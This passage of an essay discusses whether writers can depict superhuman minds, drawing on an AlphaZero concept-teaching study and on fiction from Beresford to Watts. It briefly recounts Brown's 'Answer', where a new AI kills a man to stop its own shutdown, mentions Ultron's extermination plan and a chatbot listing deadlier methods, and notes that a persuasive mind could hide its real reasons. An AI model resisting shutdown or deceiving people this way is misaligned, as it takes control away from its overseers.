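The researchers found these ideas by using the way AlphaZero chooses a move. It explores many possible continuations, and its neural network represents each position along the way as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had explored. They then searched for a list of weights, v, that made the weighted sum v · z higher along the preferred continuation, keeping as many weights as possible at zero. Such a list, which they called a concept, picks out something that AlphaZero's plan tends to increase. For something the plan avoids,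 they looked for weights that made the sum lower. To illustrate each concept, they made puzzles from other positions where the same weights separated good continuations from bad ones.

The researchers also had to show that a concept was useful and new. They tested its usefulness by teaching it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and checking whether that version improved on puzzles it hadn't seen. They measured its novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept more accurately than patterns from human games. Near the end of the network, the network's representations of positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The researchers treat these counts as a rough indication that AlphaZero has concepts that people don't.

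Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers gave no verbal explanation and didn't say which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
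| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If the teaching had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be much stronger evidence. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error must be at least 0.3, given eight rises, two falls and scores in whole puzzles.

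The researchers present the study only as a proof of concept. They note that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiment on the weaker program included a similar comparison, but the one on humans did not. The first selection step had also removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, so the grandmasters' results do not show whether people could learn those.

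One chess puzzle shows how people can follow an idea they failed to find. The grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems pointless until several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six by the usual count. White stands better after this exchange because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. If the pawn were still at home, White would be losing. A club player can follow this explanation, although a world champion missed the idea. One of the grandmasters called another of AlphaZero's solutions a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

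These results fit the view that people can often understand what they couldn't have invented. They go slightly further, because the grandmasters had to find new moves themselves, not just approve AlphaZero's. But the four are among the top 0.004 per cent of rated players in the world, and even they missed about half of the final puzzles. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players partly because the new ideas might be just within their reach, given some guidance. An ordinary reader is much further below AlphaZero's level and might learn nothing from the same lines of play without a commentary.

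Other research gives mixed evidence on how foreign a chess program's thinking is. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human concepts from the program's network, although it was never trained on human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. If each test was an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, 50 per cent is no better than guessing. So the network may start from concepts that people share but rely more on other concepts for its strength. People may still be able to learn those, since the concepts that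 Schut and colleagues taught also came from late layers.

### Plans in an open world

Chess is an unusually favourable case for a reader. The rules are complete, both players see the whole board, and everybody agrees on what counts as winning. A reader who doubts a move can try every reply they can think of, then check the move with another program if they run out of ideas. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the value of an idea is easier to test there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

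A plan to take over a company or end a war contains steps such as "the finance minister will resign". No rule makes the minister resign, so a reader can only judge how likely it is. Small errors in these judgements compound quickly. If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each has a 99 per cent chance given that the earlier ones worked, the plan works about 90 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it works about 35 per cent. A reader who finds every step plausible but can't tell 90 per cent from 99 doesn't know whether the plan is brilliant or bad.

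The reader may also lack the facts a step depends on and be unable to check them in a reasonable time. A reader can judge a proof by working through it, but a plan for reforming a country's schools might take twenty years to test. A mind that understands people well could also give them reasons that convince them but aren't its real reasons. Political advice has no equivalent of the mechanical check that each line of a proof must pass, however persuasive it sounds.

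The evidence from games and proofs suggests that people can follow some superhuman thinking if it breaks into steps they can test for themselves. But with plans in an open world, a reader could understand each step and the planner's stated reasons for expecting it, and still have little idea whether the planner is right.

### Describing a mind from outside

The blogger James Wallace Harris thinks none of this should stop a novelist. In March 2025, on Classics of Science Fiction, he called it "silly" to say that nobody can write about superintelligence because nobody knows what it feels like. Campbell published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, and about atomic bombs before 1945. Harris borrows the idea of an umwelt, the world as a particular species perceives it, from the journalist Ed Yong's book *An Immense World*. We can study a dog's senses and work out what it perceives,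 he says, even if we can't imagine being one. A writer could do the same for a superior mind, then describe what it does with its perceptions.

Harris is right that a description doesn't require shared experience. But the claim about thoughts, one of three that people make in Vinge's name, is about how a mind reasons. An author could know how a mind feels or what it senses without knowing how it reasons. Harris mentions people who see four primary colours instead of three. A writer can easily give a character that ability, but it may not make the character any cleverer.

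His comparison with space travel is a stronger objection to the claim about actions. A rocket in a story doesn't have to fly, so the writer can say that it reached the Moon and leave out the engineering. In the same way, a writer can say that a superior mind cured a disease and leave out the cure. The comparison fails when the story shows a clever plan in detail, because the description is then the plan itself, and a reader can judge whether it is good.

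Harris's examples mostly avoid this difficulty by staying close to the human range. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, Charlie Gordon becomes a genius after an operation, learning languages and excelling in academic work. Harris says that Charlie reaches the maximum of current human abilities, so Keyes could model Charlie's achievements on those of real people. The engineered humans in Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain* need less sleep, which gives them more time to learn and work. Someone who gave up eight hours of sleep entirely would have only 50% more waking time, a very mild form of the advantage a speed superintelligence has.

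Harris's objection barely weakens Vinge's claim about the world. Harris says that writers need only imagine slight improvements to human beings and ask what effects they would have, as the film *Gattaca* does with people who have carefully selected genes and get the better jobs. But Vinge was writing about minds far above the human level. The transformed humans in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* are closer to what Vinge had in mind, and Harris finds them "almost impossible to imagine".

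## Making a character seem cleverer than its author

An author writing a brilliant character has advantages the character lacks. She can take months over a decision the character makes on the spot, and she can ask other people for help. If nothing good occurs to her, she can go back and change the circumstances. She also knows everything that is hidden from the characters and decides what happens when they act.

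Yudkowsky described three ways to exploit these advantages in his *Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, published on Tumblr in 2014. In Arbital's summary, an author can plant the means of a solution in earlier chapters, choose only puzzles that the character can solve, and declare that an idea works when it only seems good. Yudkowsky called these "sneaky artifices".

### Planting the solution

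In Dan Wells's novel *Bluescreen*, everyone has a computer in their head, and pop-up advertisements intrude on people's vision. The heroine, a gamer and hacker, gets caught in a shootout between two gangs. Wells wanted her to stop the fight by thinking, but he was stuck. In *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of the novelists' podcast Writing Excuses, he explains that after a few days he thought of the advertisements, which he had put into the story earlier. He had her blind the gunmen with them, an idea that comes to her in seconds.

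The reader sees a hacker under fire use something that had been in plain view all along. If the story had not already mentioned the advertisements, Wells could have gone back and added them, but a character in a gunfight can't go back and add what they need.

Planting clues also leaves fewer combinations to search. Suppose a person knows 100,000 facts and can escape a predicament by combining two of them. That person has about five billion pairs to consider. A novel might mention 200 things that could matter, which leaves 19,900 pairs, and the author has already picked the right one. The character seems to have found the answer among everything they know, but the author only had to put two things in the same book.

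A character's solution won't seem clever if the author introduces what it depends on too late. *On rationalist fiction* (First Church of Space Jesus, 2015) restates the rules of a genre whose characters solve their problems by explicit reasoning. Two of the rules are that a tool must appear before anyone uses it and that readers should know how the fictional world works even when the characters don't. Wells likewise complains about mysteries in which the detective produces an offshore account that the reader had never heard of.

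A plant can also be so obvious that the reader solves the problem before the character does. Mary Robinette Kowal, another novelist on the podcast, wants readers to work out the answer just after the character. When she revises, she sometimes deletes steps from the character's reasoning so that the character reaches the answer a moment sooner.

Detective writers often plant clues by working backwards from the solution. In Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Red-Headed League", thieves are tunnelling from a pawnbroker's cellar into a bank. Sherlock Holmes calls at the shop to look at the knees of the assistant's trousers, and their state confirms his suspicion. Doyle only had to work out what digging does to trousers. Holmes had to infer the cause from their state, which gardening or laying floors could also have produced. Holmes therefore appears to have solved a harder problem than Doyle did, as if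 Doyle had multiplied two numbers to get 8,051 and Holmes had factored it.

An author who works backwards from the solution doesn't have to deduce it, but still has to think of it. The method therefore suits a detective, who explains what human criminals have done, better than a superior mind that has to invent something new.

One contributor to *Writing a Super Intelligent AI*, an online question-and-answer thread for writers, takes the method to its extreme, advising the author to decide what the AI wants, write the story, and treat whatever happens as the AI's plan. Ideally, the AI tells one person one thing and then waits. The AI succeeds, but no steps lead to its success, and the reader can't tell such a plan from a coincidence.

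Another contributor to the thread, a professor who works with AI, points out that some things can't be known from the available data, however intelligent the observer. Examples are the next coin flip, a traffic jam caused by an overturned truck, and whether a particular man will fall for a ruse. If a plan needs ten independent events to turn out right, each with even odds, it will work about once in a thousand attempts. A mind that succeeded with such a plan would be lucky, and a cleverer one would have prepared for events it couldn't predict, such as the traffic jam.

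### Choosing the problem

Suppose an author thinks up fifty predicaments and finds a good way out of five. She writes only those five into the novel, so the reader meets a character who escapes every time. If the predicaments had come at random, someone able to solve one in ten would solve five in a row only once in 100,000 tries. The solutions may be good, but the success rate is misleading.

The illusion weakens when readers ask how the character got into trouble. Batman has no superpowers, so he has to think his way out of traps. A commenter on the authors' blog Mad Genius Club repeats a story that Batman's writers had trouble getting him into traps, because it is better to avoid a trap than to escape one. The difficulty grows with the character's intelligence. The author has to find a problem that troubles the character but that the author can solve, and for a mind far above the human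 level there may be no such problem.

An author who picks a problem she can solve may also overlook an easier solution. In the blog's main post, the novelist Sarah Hoyt recalls that her elder son read a story she had published in *Analog* and asked why the character didn't start by doing one simple thing that would have made the rest unnecessary. She had no answer, and the editors hadn't noticed either. She thinks they had been concentrating, as she had, on the technological problem. She could repair the story by ruling out the simple option in its second paragraph, but only because somebody had told her about it.

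Hoyt's son was one reader, and a popular serial may have thousands. Yudkowsky published his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online in instalments, and at one point readers proposed so many inventive ways out of the hero's predicament that he worried the chapter with his own solution might be an anticlimax.

### Declaring that the plan works

Plans that seem excellent often fail in real life, but an author can simply write that they work. The advertisements in *Bluescreen* end the gunfight because Wells says they do, although armed men who suddenly can't see might well keep shooting. The character seems to have superb judgement, but the author only had to think of a plan that sounds right.

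A character stops seeming brilliant when the audience can see that its plan is bad. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* as an example. Ultron, a supposedly brilliant AI that wants to exterminate humanity, attaches rockets to a city to lift it and drop it like a meteor, and guards the city with robots that the heroes can fight hand to hand. When asked for more effective methods in December 2024, the chatbot GPT-4o promptly listed several, including an engineered virus.

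The site proposes that if a large part of the audience could think of a better plan, a dangerously smart villain would have thought of it too. This test is useful for rejecting plans, but a plan that passes may be no better than what the audience could think of, which is well short of superhuman.

Yudkowsky claims that the three artifices allow only "a limited violation of Vinge's Law". An author can sometimes get more intelligence out of a character than she puts in as work, but he warns that "You cannot get something for nothing." In each case the author must start with an idea of her own, which the artifice makes look quicker, less prepared or more reliable than it was. Yudkowsky accuses Hollywood of trying to depict genius with no thinking at all, and If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a character who gets a British accent and a fancy vocabulary.

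Some signs of genius that take the author little effort do persuade readers, though. Amal El-Mohtar, a guest on Writing Excuses, was writing a brilliant time-travelling spy and felt she didn't know spy fiction well enough, so she made the spy constantly and conspicuously confident. Kowal has dyscalculia, a difficulty with arithmetic, but Elma, the heroine of her novel *The Calculating Stars*, is a mathematician. Everyone in the book treats Elma as the fastest calculator alive, so Kowal can usually give Elma's answers without showing the calculations.

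These devices make readers believe in a character's intelligence without giving the character anything intelligent to do. They work until the character has to demonstrate that intelligence. Wells compares that moment to a horror film showing its monster. If Elma's celebrated mathematics had turned out to be simple, readers would have been more disappointed than if they had never seen it.

Kowal avoided this by borrowing from experts. The formula that Elma explains at length to a congressional hearing comes from the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun's plan for an expedition to Mars. She gets through roughly the first sixteenth of it, and her capable listeners can't follow. Kowal also leaves blanks in her manuscripts for experts to fill in. An author writing a superintelligent character can get the same help with orbital mechanics, but not with ideas that are beyond any human expert.

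### Months of work in seconds of thought

Arbital paraphrases Larry Niven, who wrote *Ringworld*, as saying that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that takes the author months to compose or solve, but that superhumanly intelligent characters are still very hard to write.

Suppose an author spends 500 hours on a puzzle, about three months of full-time work, and her character solves it in ten seconds. Five hundred hours is 1.8 million seconds, so the character seems to think 180,000 times as fast as she does. To reach the million-to-one ratio that Vinge gave his imaginary prisoner, she would have to spend nearly 2,800 hours, or about sixteen months, on the same ten seconds.

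She can do this for only a few moments in the story. If she has 4,000 working hours for a novel, spending 500 hours on each of eight decisions would leave no time to write it. At 180,000 hours of thought for each hour of the character's life, a single sixteen-hour day would take her 2.88 million hours, or more than 1,400 years of full-time work.

Kowal gets more out of the hours she spends on a character's reasoning by showing it early in the story. The character considers one option after another on the page, much as Kowal did when she was looking for the answer. Later, the character can jump straight to a conclusion, and readers assume that the same careful reasoning took place.

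An author can spend 500 hours on a puzzle that her character solves in ten seconds, but every thought she puts into it is one a human has had, so the character is only a speed superintelligence. To depict quality superintelligence, the author would need an idea that she couldn't reach even in 5,000 hours.

The difference is less clear to a reader, who sees only the finished plan. Someone who could never have devised it may think it came from a different kind of mind. An author who consults specialists can also give a character better ideas than she could have had alone, so Vinge's law is too strict if it refers only to the author's own intelligence. The limit is what she and everyone she can draw on can think of.

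A single author can miss much of what an idea implies. Larry Niven's Pak protectors are hyperintelligent beings, and in his fiction humans descend from the immature form of the species. In Slashdot's *Ladies and Gentlemen, Dr. Larry Niven*, an interview with questions from readers, he says that fans have found implications he had overlooked. One fan explained why humans have such a poor sense of smell. With a keener one, protectors would reject outsiders as mates for their descendants because they smelled different, which would lead to inbreeding.

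Niven also says there that the original protectors have intelligence but not wisdom, because they are too reflexive. This makes them easier to write, since a protector can do something foolish without contradicting the claim that it is brilliant.

### Writing from inside the superior mind

As a young writer, Hoyt thought characters would seem smart if they did things clearly beyond an ordinary mind. She found these characters seemed baffling and a little crazy, so she now shows their reasoning. But an author can show only reasoning that she can write. The problem is worst when the superior mind narrates the story, because every sentence is then a sample of its thinking.

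Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), which he expanded into a novel in 1966, consists of reports by Charlie Gordon, a man with an IQ of 68 who has an operation to triple it. Charlie heads his first report "progris riport", but his spelling improves over the following weeks. When he discovers punctuation, he puts it everywhere, then reads a grammar book and gets it right. The reports have dates, so readers can see how fast he is learning.

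Keyes supplies style and speed without having to write beyond his own ability. Because readers remember "progris riport", ordinary educated prose is enough to make Charlie seem brilliant. Keyes also had a model for the beginning. In his memoir, he recalled a pupil in a class for slow learners who asked whether he could move to a regular class if he worked hard and became smart.

Keyes only asserts most of Charlie's achievements at his peak. Charlie says he reads scientific work in several languages, and he is annoyed to find that one of his doctors knows little advanced mathematics. His great discovery is that artificially raised intelligence deteriorates at a rate proportional to the increase. Keyes gives the title of Charlie's paper and this conclusion, but not the data or the mathematics. He simply makes the theory true in the story, though he also demonstrates it painfully as Charlie's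 own mind fails and the spelling mistakes return.

Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) is a harder case because its narrator starts with normal intelligence and becomes smarter. After Leon Greco nearly drowns, doctors repair his brain damage with a drug called hormone K, and each dose also raises his intelligence. In his notes to the collection *Stories of Your Life and Others*, Chiang wrote that he had been thinking about when better memory and faster pattern recognition turn into a new mode of cognition. In this report's terms, he was asking when speed superintelligence becomes quality superintelligence.

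The abilities Chiang shows most convincingly fall short of that point. Greco can recall fourteen digits, chat with a friend while calculating the reflections on a pair of gears, and learn a physical skill in two or three attempts. One of his tricks is also clever in a way readers can check. He plants a program in the motor vehicle department's computer to substitute another picture whenever anyone requests his, then tells the authorities what he has done. He expects them to take this for a boast and conclude that he is arrogant in a way they can exploit.

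Chiang mostly has to assert that Greco has new concepts without showing them. Greco reports that physics "admits of a lovely unification" but doesn't say what it is. He is also writing a poem that he compares to "*Finnegans Wake* multiplied by Pound's *Cantos*", and he explains that he makes new words by putting existing ones through the declensions of another language. The critical commentary *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* objects that James Joyce already did this in *Finnegans Wake*. Explaining the method makes the poem easier to believe in but less superhuman.

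Reynolds, another man enhanced by the hormone, announces himself to Greco by making five of Greco's shares fall at once, choosing companies whose initials rearrange to spell "Greco". Readers can see how impressive this is, but Chiang doesn't explain how anyone could do it. When the two men meet, Reynolds sums up a revolutionary insight into society in five words, and Greco replies with seven. Chiang describes what the words convey but prints none of them.

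The commentary concludes that Greco never says anything Chiang could not have said. It argues that printing something incomprehensible instead would not be smart of a narrator addressing ordinary people. It would also prove nothing, since readers couldn't tell it from nonsense. A review on David's Book World praises Chiang for showing enough of Greco's abilities to convey their flavour without becoming tedious. That is good evidence that the story works as fiction, which it can do without showing any superhuman thoughts.

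Stanisław Lem wrote out his superintelligent character's thoughts. In "Golem XIV", published in parts in 1973 and 1981, the US military builds a supercomputer that loses interest in strategy and lectures to scientists instead. In its first lecture, it argues that organisms exist to transmit the genetic code, not the other way round. It adds that evolution's later products are more poorly engineered than its early ones. For example, an alga lives directly on sunlight, while an animal has to find food.

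These are real ideas, set out at length, and readers can argue with them. The first was still unfamiliar to most people in 1973, three years before Richard Dawkins made it famous in *The Selfish Gene*. But the machine's views on evolution are those of a very clever and well-read man, Lem himself, who had already criticised evolution's workmanship in *Summa Technologiae* (1964).

The lecture form gives Lem an excuse for any limits in what Golem says. Golem tells its human audience that it has to come down to their level, so the limits might be theirs rather than the machine's. It would be sensible for a superintelligence to do this, but the same excuse would cover a dull lecture. Lem only asserts the higher levels of thought that Golem says it could reach, just as Chiang only asserts Greco's physics. Lem nevertheless took a risk that Chiang avoided with the five words and the seven. A reader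 who finds Golem's argument about evolution unconvincing has a reason to doubt that Golem is as intelligent as Lem claims.

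## Keeping the superhuman mind out of sight

Keyes, Chiang and Lem let a superior mind speak for itself, which risked making it seem ordinary. Many writers have avoided that risk by keeping the superman offstage or showing him as a child, in disguise or senile, all devices Vinge recommended in 1987. Vinge's examples of the last three were the gifted children in Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom* (1953), the disguised superior beings in Campbell's "The Idealists", and an episode of the television comedy *Quark* that made fun of a senile superman. Vinge remarked that Campbell never mentioned senility to him, which suggests that the other options were partly Campbell's advice.

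When a superior character is a child, in disguise or senile, the author can write ordinary behaviour and readers will accept that there is more to the character than they are seeing. An author who keeps the superman offstage doesn't need such an excuse, but has to find someone else to write about. In E. V. Odle's *The Clockwork Man* (1923), a malfunctioning cyborg from the far future turns up at a village cricket match. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Superman* points out that Odle carefully keeps the real superhumans, who built the cyborg, offstage. Readers can judge them only by this faulty example of their work.

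### A boy who reads the encyclopaedia

Several of these devices appear in J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911). HiLobrow's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (2025) announced a new edition with an introduction by Ted Chiang. Literary Hub published the introduction, in which Chiang says the novel is generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence. Its hero, Victor Stott, is the son of a famous cricketer who wanted to raise a boy without habits so that he could teach him to play exceptionally well. Victor is born with an enormous head, and he has no interest in cricket. Henry Challis, a rich landowner, lets him use his library freely.

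Before he is five, Victor reads a multi-volume dictionary in about forty hours and then spends three weeks on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He hardly speaks. Challis's secretary, Lewes, thinks the boy is only pretending to read. When Challis wishes that Victor would answer questions, Lewes replies that the boy is too clever to give himself away. The two men then look over Victor's shoulder, but even from there it is hard to tell whether he understands the pages or is just turning them, and the reader sees no more than they do. When an author keeps a brilliant mind out of sight, readers may doubt that it exists, and Beresford has Lewes raise this doubt before they do.

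Beresford therefore needed Victor to demonstrate something, and he chose an examination by an education committee. A headmaster asks for the square root of 226, and Victor answers 15.03329, "to five places". None of the examiners can check this without pencil and paper. (The root is about 15.033296, so Victor truncates instead of rounding.) He defines the binomial theorem, says that chemists have properly described 81 elements, and gives the atomic weight of uranium as 238.5. Beresford could have found all of this with a reference book and some arithmetic. The committee's chairman mutters about extraordinary powers of memory, and that is a fair description of Victor's answers.

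Victor's deeper thoughts reach the reader only at second hand. After Victor's downfall, Challis tells the narrator what he concluded from a conversation with the boy. Challis reasons that people enjoy solving problems and lose interest in solved ones, so someone who knew everything would have no reason to act, and "Perfect knowledge implies the peace of death." An educated man could have thought of this without a prodigy's help. Chiang doesn't believe it and doubts that any scientist does. But a reader who finds it unconvincing can't blame Victor, because the reader can't tell how much of it was his.

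The narrator, a journalist, further distances the reader from Victor. Halfway through, he apologises for his feeble methods and admits to filling in the facts from his imagination. He had planned to write a biography of Victor's father, and a large part of the book describes cricket matches. Chiang calls the amount of cricket a mystery, but whatever the reason for it, Beresford didn't have to write a superhuman mind on those pages.

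### Supermen who die in time

Victor fails to recognize the threat from a local clergyman who considers him a dangerous heretic, and Victor dies before he can do much. Chiang thinks Victor's early death spared Beresford from having to depict the inconceivable, but adds that Victor was so detached that he might never have done anything.

Chiang finds the same solution in two stories that appeared in magazines in 1931. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved", a man named Pollard puts himself through artificially accelerated evolution. Attebery's *Super Men* describes how his body shrivels as his intellect advances. Pollard plans to conquer humankind, but further evolution reduces him to simple protoplasm first. In John Taine's *Seeds of Life*, which came out as a book in 1951, accelerated evolution turns a man named Bork into a genius who renames himself De Soto. He also plans to conquer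 humankind but dies before he can. Readers learn what these supermen want, but Hamilton and Taine never had to work out how a superior mind would conquer the world.

Olaf Stapledon went further in *Odd John* (1935), whose narrator mentions Victor Stott as a real person. John is much more practical than Victor. He learns to fight after meeting a bully, and decides to get rich after interviewing an industrialist. Chiang thinks this practicality let Stapledon keep the story going long enough to explore issues that Beresford couldn't. But a sensible human might also decide to learn to fight or make money. At five, John announces that he has finished with mathematics, because "You can't suck the same piece of sugar for ever." A clever child could make that comparison, and Stapledon leaves out the mathematics. According to Black Gate's *Let’s Found a New Species*, the novel's narrator admits on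 the first page that he is unreliable.

John discovers other superhumans, who have stayed in hiding, which is Vinge's disguise on a larger scale. They have had little effect on the world, so Stapledon didn't need to imagine a different history. John and the others eventually start a community of their own, and when the world's nations treat it as a threat, they choose to die rather than fight the whole planet. A reader may wonder why a group of superior minds could find no third option, but Stapledon would have had to think of one himself to write it.

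Chiang's explanation for all these deaths is plausible, but it can't be the only one. According to the SF Encyclopedia, most early writers of such stories were harshly critical of their own society and sided with the superhuman, and they disposed of him because they thought that society had no place for him. The hero of Philip Wylie's *Gladiator* (1930) has a superhuman body and an ordinary mind, so Wylie had no superior thoughts to hide. Even so, the hero decides that he has no place among humans and invites God to strike him dead, and God does.

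The fashion changed in 1940 with A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, whose persecuted hero grows up, gains command of his powers and becomes something like a messiah. Campbell published it in *Astounding*, which he later renamed *Analog*, and Attebery calls van Vogt his most reliable producer of superman stories. Campbell was also the editor who told Vinge that nobody could write one, but van Vogt's slans are telepaths. To show that a character can read minds, an author only has to write down what other people are thinking, which is far easier than showing that the character thinks better than they do. The hero is also a child for much of the book. Authors used children partly to win sympathy for their supermen, so this device, like death, was not only a way to hide the superior mind.

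### Bystanders and last words

Beresford and Stapledon both used an ordinary person as narrator. The familiar model is Dr Watson, who narrates nearly all of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Watson sees the same rooms and clients as Holmes, so readers get much of the evidence but only Watson's idea of what it means. In "The Adventure of the Blanched Soldier" (1926), Doyle has Holmes narrate instead. He soon misses Watson, whose expressions of wonder could make Holmes's systematic common sense look like a marvel. Holmes also complains that he has to reveal links in his reasoning that Watson would have concealed until the end.

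Watson conceals Holmes's reasoning only until the final pages, where Holmes explains it, so Doyle had to be able to write that explanation. The ordinary narrator of a superhuman's life may never get an explanation, or may hear one he can't follow and leave it out, so the author never has to write it. The narrator describes his own amazement instead, and readers have to decide whether to trust his judgement of someone he admits he doesn't understand.

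A story can also let the superior mind speak directly, if it speaks only once. In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story of about a page, engineers connect all the computers on ninety-six billion planets. One of them asks the new machine whether there is a God, and it replies at once that now there is. Another man leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

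Anybody could have written the machine's reply. It is frightening because of who is speaking, and the lightning shows that the machine can back up its claim. Readers also understand why it protects the switch, since it could hardly pursue any goal while turned off. They don't find out what its goal is, what else it knows or how it controls the weather. Brown ends the story before anyone asks a second question, which might have required an answer that only a superior mind could give.

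Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) has to give its AI far more dialogue. Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system with a woman's voice. For most of the film she is funny, curious and sometimes hurt, all of which a human screenwriter can write. Late in the story she tells him that she is talking to 8,316 other people while she talks to him, and that she is in love with 641 of them. She then leaves with all the other operating systems for a place she can't describe. She compares her life with Theodore to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite.

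The numbers and the comparison convey speed superintelligence quite well by making Samantha seem immensely fast. The audience never learns what she thinks about in the spaces between the words. Because she leaves, Jonze can end the film without showing what the world would become if such minds stayed, and Theodore's city looks the same as before. Theodore and the audience have only her word for why she has to go. Jonze doesn't explain why all the operating systems leave, or why none leaves a lesser copy behind for a lonely customer.

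In a longer story, an author can have a human speak for the superior mind. In Peter Watts's novel *Echopraxia* (2014), the Bicamerals, a religious order, have rewired their brains and joined them into a hive mind. They can no longer communicate normally, so they employ people whom Reactor calls "jargonauts" to translate and patent their discoveries. Matt Hilliard notes in his Strange Horizons review that the Bicamerals have also won many Nobel prizes. A reader can infer from the patents and prizes that the discoveries are real and valuable, but not how the hive made them. Lem's supercomputer Golem is more exposed to a reader's objections because it lectures in its own voice, while the Bicamerals' interpreters can truthfully say that they don't fully understand the hive's work either.

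### An ordinary man in *Echopraxia*

The main character of *Echopraxia* is Daniel Brüks, a field biologist rather than one of the interpreters. He has no enhancements, in a century when most people have some. He is camping in the Oregon desert when a vampire, Valerie, attacks the Bicamerals' monastery. In Watts's fiction, vampires were an extinct species that preyed on humans until people revived them for their powerful intellects. Brüks takes refuge with the Bicamerals and ends up on their spaceship, with Valerie also aboard. They are going to a power station near the Sun, where the Bicamerals expect to find something alien. Wolfe (2014), in *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Peter Watts*, says that Brüks is there to help readers keep their bearings. Di Filippo (2014), in *Paul Di Filippo reviews Peter Watts*, describes him as the "dumbest", slowest and most baffled player in the game.

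In ActuSF's *Interview VO 2015* (2015), Watts said he was about as likely to describe a posthuman mind successfully as a lemur would be to describe his. If posthumans behave in ways readers can understand, he argued, they aren't really posthuman. If they don't, nothing in the story makes sense, and the author might as well be inventing random events. He called this "a kind of Catch-22" in a Reddit post that Dunn reproduces in *Blindsight & Echopraxia by Peter Watts* (2018). He added that incomprehensibility gives an author a convenient way to hide shortcomings, and that readers would be right to call it a lazy writer's cheat.

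The first half of this dilemma is too strong, because the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess could follow some moves they had failed to find. Watts could in principle let readers understand a posthuman plan, unless posthumans are as far above people as people are above lemurs. But he is also human, and he would have to think of the plan himself.

Brüks was also Watts's answer to readers of his earlier novel *Blindsight* (2006), who had complained that it had nobody they could relate to. He gave them a normal human, then surrounded him with beings who always outthink him. Watts compared Brüks to a capuchin monkey at a neuroscience conference, and accepted that many readers ended up as confused and frustrated as the monkey would be.

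He had not meant them to stay that way. About four months after publication, Watts explained in a blog post, *Jewels and Cataracts*, that he had built in some confusion because posthuman motives must be partly opaque to ordinary people. By the end, though, he wanted readers to know what had happened, see that Valerie's actions fitted either of two explanations, and wonder which was right. Too many never worked out what had happened, and he concluded that he had "fucked up the delivery". He thought he had tried too hard not to talk down to his readers, and that his prose was so ornate that it obscured the story.

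On Amazon, 84 per cent of the people who rated the book gave it four or five stars, and its average of 4.4 was higher than the 4.0 for *Blindsight*. Watts wondered whether only devoted fans had read it, and a commenter warned him not to treat such ratings as a scientific sample.

Another commenter on the post put the book down unsure who had done what. A third was baffled, then learned from discussions that he had understood the events after all, and was still confused. Watts could have addressed these complaints with plainer prose. Others had more to do with Brüks. One reader said that the narrator of *Blindsight* was part of the plot, whereas the plot just happened to Brüks. Another felt no reason to care when the Bicamerals started dying, because they were so alien and Brüks was a passive outsider. Clearer writing wouldn't have fixed that, because a man who can't understand the plans around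 him can't do much about them. An author who uses him as the viewpoint therefore gives up a good deal of suspense.

Some critics regard the confusion as a strength. Seliger (2015), in *Echopraxia*, defends the novel as an "open work", Umberto Eco's term for art that leaves its audience to complete the meaning. Life already feels disordered and discontinuous, he argues, and will feel more so once humans create beings they can't comprehend, so a disordered book suits such a future. A commenter on *Blurbs and Bufo*, another post on Watts's blog, quotes the critic Steven Shaviro, who thinks Brüks anchors the novel "precisely because he does not quite understand most of what happens to him". A commenter on Watts's later post instead blamed the audience, saying that years of undemanding films had left science fiction readers wanting to know everything, and that literary readers would readily accept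 the same techniques.

Shaviro's point is the strongest, because readers can share a character's bewilderment even if they never find out what caused it. Seliger is right that confusion would be realistic, but an author with no plan could produce the same confusion with much less work. Watts plainly did have a plan, and some readers recovered parts of it. One realized on reflection that the ship's pilot had stopped insulting Brüks in every sentence, which was a clue that Brüks was carrying an alien organism that was altering his mind. Several others found the book much easier to follow the second time, which wouldn't have happened if its events were random.

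### Why one plan and not another

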